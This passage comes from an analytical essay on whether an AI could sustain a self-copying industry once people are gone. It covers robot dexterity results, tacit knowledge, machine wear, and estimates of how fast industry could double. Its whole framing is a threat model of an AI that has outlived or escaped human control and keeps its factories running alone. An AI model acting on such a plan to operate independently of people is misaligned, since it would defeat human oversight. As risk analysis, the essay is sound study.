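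Models trained for robot control have the same weakness. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives a 45% success rate on 30 varied tasks. In *Beyond Actions* (2026), the best model completed 37% of simulated two-handed tasks but only 9% of assembly attempts, and a self-copying industry would need assembly constantly. *X2Real* (2026) reports that one model's success rate fell from 54% to 34% when conditions differed from its training. General models may soon surpass these success rates, but Apple's twelve real tasks included no assembly or repair.

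A trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, shows how much harder production work can be for robots than laboratory tests. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) trained two robot arms for one job, taking a clear plastic bag of accessories from a pile and tucking it into a box beside the product. They had only about two weeks on site, and they used an earlier kind of robot-control model, which they showed 2,535 examples, about ten hours of work.

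The results fell short of what Zhu and colleagues expected. In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, so the box would not close flat. In 23%, the robot picked up several bags at once. The researchers do not state the overall success rate, but their percentages fit 13 failures in each test of 30 bags, which would mean a success rate of about 57%.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

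In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that more training of the usual kind will not fix such problems. AI learned to transcribe speech and label images from huge amounts of data, but engineers had first worked out how to capture the right data. For speech, they could build on decades of work by telephone companies, which had found which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it or play it back.

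Yet people rely heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In an experiment by neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

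Brooks therefore thinks that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which were training robots on videos of people at work, were collecting the wrong data. A video shows how fingers move but not what they feel. Brooks also says nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Most robot hands are still two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

The usual reply is that robots can use other senses. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier argued that cameras cannot do everything an eye does, but self-driving cars compensate with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand might likewise combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared.

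Apple's experiment supports this reply for a range of everyday tasks. The arm had nothing like human touch, but the model partly compensated by reasoning about what it saw. When a shelf outside the cameras' view blocked the arm, the model inferred the shelf's position from how far the arm had moved. It also learned that heavy objects slip from a simple pinch, and it lifted a drill by closing the gripper under the drill's head so it could not slide out.

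Johansson's experiment also supports both sides. Losing fingertip touch made the woman slow and clumsy, but she did light the match. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice, so a robot might do worse. But an AI that only had to keep its machines running could accept slow work in many places. It could also give the machines bigger knobs for clumsy hands, as Lee suggests. The NASA factory's designers could likewise choose parts that were easy for robots to handle.

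This would not help with salvaged equipment, which people built for human fingers. Some delicate work would also be hard to avoid, because a motor needs tightly wound wire and a seal has to sit exactly in its groove. The poor results on assembly and precise contact suggest that Brooks is right about delicate work, at least for now.

Forecasts for humanoids differ widely. In March 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the gap "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Six months later, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. Unitree, the second-largest maker, earned a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. But its main humanoid sells mostly to researchers and schools, so this is not evidence that using humanoids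 for manual work is profitable.

### Factories that run without anyone inside

The most automated factories use specialized machines and keep everything in a fixed place, so they don't need dexterity. Fanuc's 1981 plant was to have 100 supervisors at first and 200 later. The company still uses robots to build robots in Japan. According to a widely repeated figure from the early 2000s, its production lines can make about 50 robots a day and run for up to 30 days without supervision.

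A 30-day run needs parts for 1,500 robots. Other companies make many of those parts, and people have to stock the lines before the run and service the machines after it. The 30-day figure therefore measures how long people can stay away, but gives little indication of how much work they will have to do when they return.

Freitas and Zachary report that a Japanese government study of unmanned factories in the 1970s compared a design that still needed ten workers with an ordinary factory of about 750. The design therefore kept about 1.3% of the jobs. The study led to a seven-year research program with a budget of 12 billion yen.

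China has more recent examples. SemiAnalysis describes a Xiaomi factory that makes a smartphone every second, day and night, "with zero humans employed". At that rate it would make about 31 million phones a year. In Guangdong, robots at a factory owned by the robot maker KUKA build another robot every half hour, and a director there expects to cut this to one minute.

"Zero humans" probably describes the production lines, not everyone who keeps them running. According to the same newsletter, these robots need a perfectly ordered environment, and a small change can ruin the process. Somebody has to set up the lines for each new phone model and fix the problem when a part arrives bent. The factory also gets its chips, screens and batteries from suppliers, so it is closer to von Neumann's machine, which draws on a supply of ready-made parts, than to an industry that makes its own.

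Plans for factories with more flexible robots also include people. *ROSA* (2026), which presents software for running such factories, assumes that robots do the known tasks and human operators handle the exceptions. It cites an early example in Amazon's warehouses, where people step in when a robot fails, is unsure what to do or reaches a dangerous state.

### Why the last 1% matters

If robots took over 99% of the work in an industry of 50 million people, the remaining 1% would still amount to 500,000 full-time jobs. As in Lee's example of the mine in Chile, the number of people needed also depends on how many sites share the work. A small team could stay busy moving between machines in a plant with 5,000 jobs. A plant with 50 jobs might still need one person on duty even at night, though that person would be idle most of the time.

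The table assumes that every site keeps at least one person on duty around the clock, or 4.2 full-time workers:

| Average jobs per site | Number of sites | People needed if 99% automated | People needed if 99.9% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 420,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |

At large sites, better automation cuts the workforce almost in proportion. At small sites, it doesn't reduce the workforce until the site can safely be left unattended. If the million small sites could each run unattended for 30 days, as Fanuc's lines reportedly can, visiting workers could replace permanent staff. At 99.9% automation, each site would need about nine hours of human work every 30 days, and the total workforce for these sites would fall from 4.2 million people to about 50,000, not counting travel.

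Without people, the tasks that robots could not do would limit how long an AI's factory could run. If robots could not clear a jam that happened every day, the factory would stop within a day. If they could do everything except reline a furnace every five years, it might run for years and then stop just as completely. The percentage of work that robots can do is therefore a poor guide to the AI's survival. The AI would have to know which tasks were left, how long each could wait, and whether it could redesign the process to avoid them.

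Kulkarni (2026) argues in *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* that specialized robots are already useful in factories and more dependable than humanoids. This supports Lee's view that companies will keep pairing specialized robots with human helpers.

An AI could keep the specialized machines and use general-purpose robots as the helpers. This would take far fewer humanoids than replacing every worker with one. If each robot takes ten times as long as a person to do a task but works around the clock, doing the last 1% of 50 million jobs would require about 1.2 million robots, plus any extras needed to cover scattered sites.

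The industry could plausibly make that many. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of more than 50,000 robots in 2026. If output then doubled every year and no robots wore out, the total would pass 1.2 million in 2030.

It is less clear that the robots could do the work. In one of Lee's examples, a helper carries a box of parts to a machine, which is close to what robots can already do. The helpers' other main job is to repair the machine when it breaks. Repairs vary more, often involve parts hidden from view, and may need the precise contact that robots are worst at. The job would also include repairing the helpers themselves.

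### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even a robot with good hands would need tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but have not written down. In the semiconductor industry, thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

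In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, whose design was available in published papers. None of them got one to work from the papers alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some failed even with such help.

The study is good evidence that written instructions can leave out something essential, because expert physicists were copying a fairly simple device. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge can only be learned from other people, because the inventors of the laser had nobody to learn from and got it to work by experiment.

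Another example is a secret nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank. The United States stopped making it in 1989 and needed it again about a decade later. Few records remained, and nearly all of the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material was faulty. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern purification was removing it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so asking them would not have solved the problem.

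The engineers recovered the process by experiment, but it took years for a single material, even with the rest of the American economy supporting them. A chip plant uses hundreds of process steps, and many of them could involve a similar unexpected problem.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work while the experts are still there, because automating it is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

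The Siemens trial gives reason for caution about the first reply. Workers shake each bag to settle its contents, then curl it to fit the space. Engineers operating the robots by remote control could not do this consistently enough to teach it to the model, which also had no memory to keep track of a repeated motion such as shaking. Zhu and colleagues had to change the method, so the robot lifted the bag to let gravity settle the contents, and a second arm pressed it flat. This avoided the skill the robot lacked but did not work reliably. More time and a newer model might have given a better result.

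Apple's experiment better supports the second reply. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 practice each of the 42 simulated two-armed tasks up to 48 times, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. The model then studied its attempts and wrote notes and code for its next try. Its success rate on new arrangements of the same tasks rose from 26% to 84%, although the 84% comes from the best of five practice runs for each task.

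In one task, the robot had to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The instructions did not specify that the tile had to be the right way up. The model compared a failed attempt with a successful one and found that the symbol was upside down because the robot had picked up the tile by the wrong end. After one more round of practice, in which it also learned when to open the gripper, its success rate on new arrangements rose from 10% to 100%. This is the Fogbank problem on a small scale, since the instructions left out a condition that mattered and the model discovered it by experiment.

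The model could also put what it learned into words. When it could keep only written notes during practice, a fresh copy that read them still succeeded 82% of the time. Passing on a skill was the hard part for the laser builders, but AIs might do it much more easily once one of them had learned the skill. The notes also helped weaker models, though less. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached 43% with the notes and code that Opus had written, compared with 20% after its own practice.

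All of this happened in a simulator that reset the scene after every attempt and immediately showed whether the attempt had succeeded. A chip plant gives much slower feedback, because a batch of silicon takes about three months to go through all the steps. Apple's model practiced in up to 12 rounds of four attempts, which would take three years at three months a round, and each failed batch would use up materials and machine time. An AI could shorten this by testing single steps and running many experiments at once, but only if it had enough spare working equipment.

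## Whether machines can be replaced faster than they wear out

While an AI learns to run a chip plant, its existing machines keep wearing out. An industry without people survives only if it replaces machines at least as fast as it loses them. This depends on τ, the time the industry needs to make its own mass in new machines, and L, the average life of a machine. Each year it adds 1/τ of its mass and loses 1/L, so

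growth rate = 1/τ − 1/L.

If the copying time τ is one year and the average machine life L is five, the industry grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in about 10 months. If τ is two years and L is 1.5, the rate is about −0.17, and the industry shrinks by half in about four years. To survive, the industry needs τ to be shorter than L, so the average machine must help make more than its own weight in new machines before it fails. The NASA team's one-year copying time did not account for wear. Losing a tenth of its machines each year would reduce the factory's growth rate by a tenth.

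The formula does not include the industry's size, so a small industry could survive as well as a large one if it copied itself as quickly, except that it is more exposed to bad luck. If whole factories copy themselves and fail at random, a group of *N* factories has a (τ/L)^*N* chance of eventually dying out. If τ is one year and L is five, that chance is 20% for a single factory and less than 1% for three. If L is 1.25 years, it is 11% even for ten factories.

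### How wear adds up along the supply chain

Making a machine wears out more than the tools that shape it, because furnaces and rolling mills also wear out while they make its metal. Suppose that making a ton of machines uses up 0.1 ton of machinery and takes 1.2 tons of metal, some of which ends up as scrap. If making each ton of metal uses up another 0.05 ton of machinery, the total wear is

0.1 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.16 ton.

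The industry gains 0.84 ton for every ton it makes. If both wear figures rise to 0.5, it wears out 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 tons of machinery for every ton it makes, so it shrinks. A designer who checked each workshop separately could miss this, because each one still makes two tons of output for every ton of machinery it wears out.

The total wear per ton equals τ/L. As it approaches one, the industry has to make far more machines for each ton it gains. With total wear of 0.16, it has to make 1.19 tons of machines to gain one. If both wear figures are 0.4, the total is 0.88, and it has to make 8.3 tons. Mines, power plants and trucks all add to the total.

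### How long the equipment lasts

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses official US figures on wear. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4%. The table converts these rates into average lifespans and adds rough figures for the machines an AI would most need.

| Equipment | Typical life | Basis |
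|---|---|---|
| Data-center chips | 3–7 years | Estimates of time in service |
| Production equipment in general | 5–10 years | Official US depreciation rates |
| Lithium batteries | 10–15 years | Common planning figure for daily use |
| Factory robots | about 12 years | Assumption in industry statistics |
| Solar panels | 25–30 years or more | Gradual loss of output, about 0.5% a year |
| Power plants and lines | about 30 years | Official US depreciation rates |
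| Buildings and other structures | 25–50 years | Official US depreciation rates |
| Humanoid robots | unknown | No published record of years of factory work |

Some of these machines could last longer than the lifetimes given. Companies retire chips partly because newer ones do more work for the same power, and official depreciation also accounts for equipment becoming outdated. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, about 8% of the chips would have failed each year, which implies an average life of about 12 years.

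Other lifetime figures are too high for an industry without people, because they apply to machines that get regular maintenance. A factory robot lasts 12 years only if somebody replaces its grease, cables and worn gears. The power grid is an extreme case. Its hardware lasts for decades, but the grid might supply power for only days to months if nobody ran it.

In the fastest-growing economy that Binder models, structures and equipment each make up about half of the capital. If structures wear out at 3% a year and equipment at 15%, the average is 9%, which gives an average life of about 11 years. An industry built from ordinary equipment could therefore take up to about 11 years to make its own mass without shrinking. Metzger and colleagues worried about slow 3D printers that might need ten years to build the next generation. Even these would be just fast enough if the machines they made lasted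 as long as ordinary ones.

However, each essential kind of part has to meet the condition separately, because the average can hide a shortage. If chips make up 2% of the capital and last five years, they barely affect the average, but an industry that cannot replace them within five years will stop, however quickly it can make everything else.

### Forethought's two estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, May 2025) estimates how quickly robot factories could double in number, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it. Davidson and Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and described it as a rough research note.

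The note's first method compares the value of factories with what they add to the economy each year. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, it could in principle pay for another like it in one year. For American manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, but both figures should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of official statistics, puts the capital at $5.46 trillion. The value added was $2.68 trillion, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025). Dividing capital by annual value added gives 2.04 years. The note's error does not affect the result because both figures are off by the same factor.

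Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a doubling time of about two years, but it is closer to τ. If new factories immediately helped build more, manufacturing would double in 17 months without wear, and in 21 months with wear of 9% a year. The capital figure probably overstates the physical equipment, because it includes research and software, and 27% of it belongs to the chemical industry, which includes drug companies.

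They then adjust the two-year estimate. The time needed to build complex factories and the human labor that makes up roughly half of production costs would both lengthen it. They expect running factories day and night to outweigh the labor cost. They also assume that skilled AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude that it would be about a year or less. The economic data therefore support roughly two years, and the shorter figure depends on how much AI could improve the factories.

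The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it does $240,000 of work a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

The price covers only a small share of the factory that made the robot, because manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over many years of production. If they normally spread it over ten years but the robots have to double in *T* years, this part of the cost rises by a factor of 10/*T*. In the worst case, the whole $100,000 is factory cost, and the robot breaks even when

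$100,000 × 10/*T* = $240,000 × *T*,

which gives a *T* of about two years. If half of the price is factory cost, *T* is about a year and a half. Davidson and Hadshar also reach one to two years by this route, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the human thinking included in the robot's price. They give this method less weight than the first.

The robot's wages are useful only if they can buy parts and factory space, which other machines would have to make in an industry without people. The five-month estimate also assumes that the robot lasts that long. Five months of working around the clock is about 3,650 hours, far more than the 216 hours Figure's humanoid spent on its treadmill.

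The note also gives inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time. The main text puts it "on the order of a year", and a summary of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* gives about one doubling a year, but the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". The longer estimate fits better with the note's examples of fast growth, such as solar panels and electric cars, which have doubled about every two years.

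### Counting mines, power and transport

The first method covers only manufacturing. A machine's price also includes metal, electricity and shipping, and the mines, power stations and railroads that provide them have to grow too. Leaving out these industries is the same mistake as counting wear in the machine shop but not in the furnaces.

In 2022 mining, utilities and transport together added $1.82 trillion of value, according to the Economic Report of the President. These industries need a lot of capital for what they produce. If they hold three to five dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly value added, which is a rough guess, then they and manufacturing combined hold capital equal to 2.4 to 3.2 years of value added, compared with 2.04 years for manufacturing alone. After wear of 9% a year, the doubling time would be about two to three years.

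The private economy as a whole appears able to replace its capital faster. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts private capital other than housing at $33.7 trillion in 2022. Private industries added $23.1 trillion of value, so their capital was worth about 1.5 years of value added. But much of that value came from services such as health care and finance, which cannot be turned into machines.

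Binder's calculation avoids this problem by using input-output tables, the government's record of what each industry buys from every other. It covers 398 industries and adds public roads and water systems. For each industry, the tables show the materials it uses up, the equipment it holds and how quickly that equipment wears out. The method, which goes back to von Neumann, then finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest when all of them grow at the same rate. In symbols,

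*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists what each industry makes in a year. *Ax* is the part used up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is new equipment for growth at rate *g*. With one industry, this reduces to the formula 1/τ − 1/L.

The table shows how the result changes as Binder adds costs. Under the wartime schedule, every plant runs day and night, with stops for maintenance.

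| Included in the calculation | Doubling time, current working hours (months) | Doubling time, wartime schedule (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Wear and supply chains, with free labor | 14 | 10 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 15 | 11 |
| Mining and fossil fuels at twice the capital cost | 16 | 12 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 | 14 |
| Some output goes to people's consumption | 36 | 26 |

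An AI without people could ignore the last row. With everything else included, the economy doubles in 14 to 18 months, so adding mines, power and transport does not prevent fast growth. The doubling time is shorter than the two to three years from the rough calculation, mainly because the fastest-growing mix leaves out most consumer industries. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%.

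Wear has little effect on these results. Binder assumes that a machine loses the same share of its value each year however hard it works. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate on the wartime schedule with free labor would fall by about 2.5 percentage points from 85% a year.

The power source matters more. With robots and computers included but no delays, the economy doubles in 11 months on the wartime schedule if it keeps using fossil fuels. At the costs expected for 2030, doubling takes about 18 months with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 17 with nuclear plants. A later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), estimates that the doubling time without fossil fuels is closer to two years than one at present costs.

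The article also claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in the earlier series, making robots ten times as expensive and using ten times as much computing lengthened the doubling time from 11 to 18 months. The industry would still grow quickly, but the slowdown is significant.

Delays slow growth without changing the condition for survival. If new machines start work *T* years after the industry commits the materials, the growth rate becomes

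*g* = e^(−*gT*)/τ − 1/L.

With τ at one year and no wear, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 8 months to 15. The delay has no effect when growth is zero, so an industry can still maintain itself if τ is shorter than L. But the first delay can be dangerous if the industry starts with nothing under construction. If machines last 1.5 years on average and the first replacements take two years to arrive, only about a quarter of the original machines will still be working by then.

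These results are good evidence that a large automated industry could replace its machines faster than they wear out, but little evidence that a small one could. The tables record amounts of money, so the method assumes that an industry a millionth of the size would produce a millionth as much, but a chip plant cannot shrink that far. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, which assumes that American industry could make the advanced chips and other goods it now imports.

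The assumption of full automation is just as important. Binder argues that a few tasks that machines could not do would hardly matter, because people freed from other work would do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This argument is sound for an economy with people in it, but an AI on its own would have nobody to do those tasks.

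### Starting from the economy that exists

The fastest-growing mix of industries does not exist yet, so in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the American economy would take to reach it while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Among the key industries, power grows slowest because it is already large and new plants require a lot of capital. It doubles in 2.4 years on the wartime schedule and 4.3 years at current working hours. With realistic delays and some growth in consumption, the first doubling on the wartime schedule takes about four to five years, but the next takes only about two more.

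In Binder's model, tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse saves at most a few months, but most of the existing capital there is either housing or still serving people. An AI that had outlived people could also take apart hospitals and shopping malls, so salvage would probably help it more.

The size of the seed affects the timing less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate, fully automated industry. Even if that share is only 0.1% a year, total output doubles in about 12 years. Compound growth makes up for the small start, but only if the industry can copy itself efficiently while it is still small, which the model assumes.

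Evidence from real factories suggests that the early years would be slow. For Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how quickly yearly production was growing:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
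| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

People and ordinary factories make the robots, so these figures don't measure how fast robots could copy themselves. The six-month figure for humanoids is especially misleading because production started from almost nothing. Robotic arms, which do more factory work than any other type of robot, have the slowest growth.

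Sudden demand can speed up production. American output of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War, then almost tripled each year. From such cases, Denain and Rivière estimate that production of arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months. But an AI that has to create an industry it lacks is better compared with the synthetic rubber industry, which took four years to build from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding.

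A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when speed matters most, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and world output of some types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think this output could rise 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. Cameras and bearings are far more plentiful. An average for the whole robot industry would not show the gearbox shortage, just as an average machine life does not show a shortage of chips.

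### Cheaper machines that wear out sooner

An industry can also change τ and L by building different machines, such as the lighter, cheaper equipment Binder considers in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. People build machines to last because replacing them is expensive, but in an economy that doubles every year, a machine's output in its thirtieth year hardly matters.

For example, an industry with a τ of one year and an L of ten years has a growth rate of 0.9 per year. If flimsier machines cut τ to six months and L to two years, the rate rises to 1.5 per year. The industry grows faster but has less room for error, because an average machine helps make only four times its own weight before it fails, down from ten. An AI that mainly wanted to survive might prefer the slower, sturdier machines.

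Older production methods could also help. Binder finds that the fastest rate at which the American economy could grow if labor were free has more than halved since 1947. Companies have replaced workers with expensive machines, which raised output per worker but increased the equipment needed for each ton of steel. If robot labor were cheap, a mill that used more workers and less equipment would copy itself sooner. This is encouraging for small industries that would rely on simple technology, though making the robots and their computers would still require modern methods.

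Binder calculates a doubling time of four to eight months by combining older methods, cheaper machines, better management and the removal of offices and other things that only people need. Some of these gains are much better supported than others. A robot factory clearly doesn't need a human resources department, but how much lighter each machine could be is an engineering question that can't be worked out from economic tables. The calculation also leaves out the gain from making everything smaller, which did the most to speed up Feynman's Autofac.

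### Much faster growth

Davidson and Hadshar also describe how growth might speed up over three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers and begin to copy themselves. In the third, microscopic machines could build almost anything and double in days or weeks. Only the second stage resembles the industries discussed here, and the third is speculation about technology nobody has built.

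The argument for the speedup is that goods become cheaper as people make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate of the robot population would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They extend this trend over a billionfold increase in robot production. If the robot population initially doubles in a year, its doubling time falls to a few days in the cautious version, a few hours in the middle one, and less than a second in the fastest. The last result is absurd for machines that have to be assembled from parts, and comes from extending the trend far beyond the evidence for it.

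They therefore use living things to set a more reasonable limit. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so complex bodies can copy themselves that quickly. But rats and flies eat food that other organisms have already made from air, water and soil, so the comparison leaves out most of the manufacturing.
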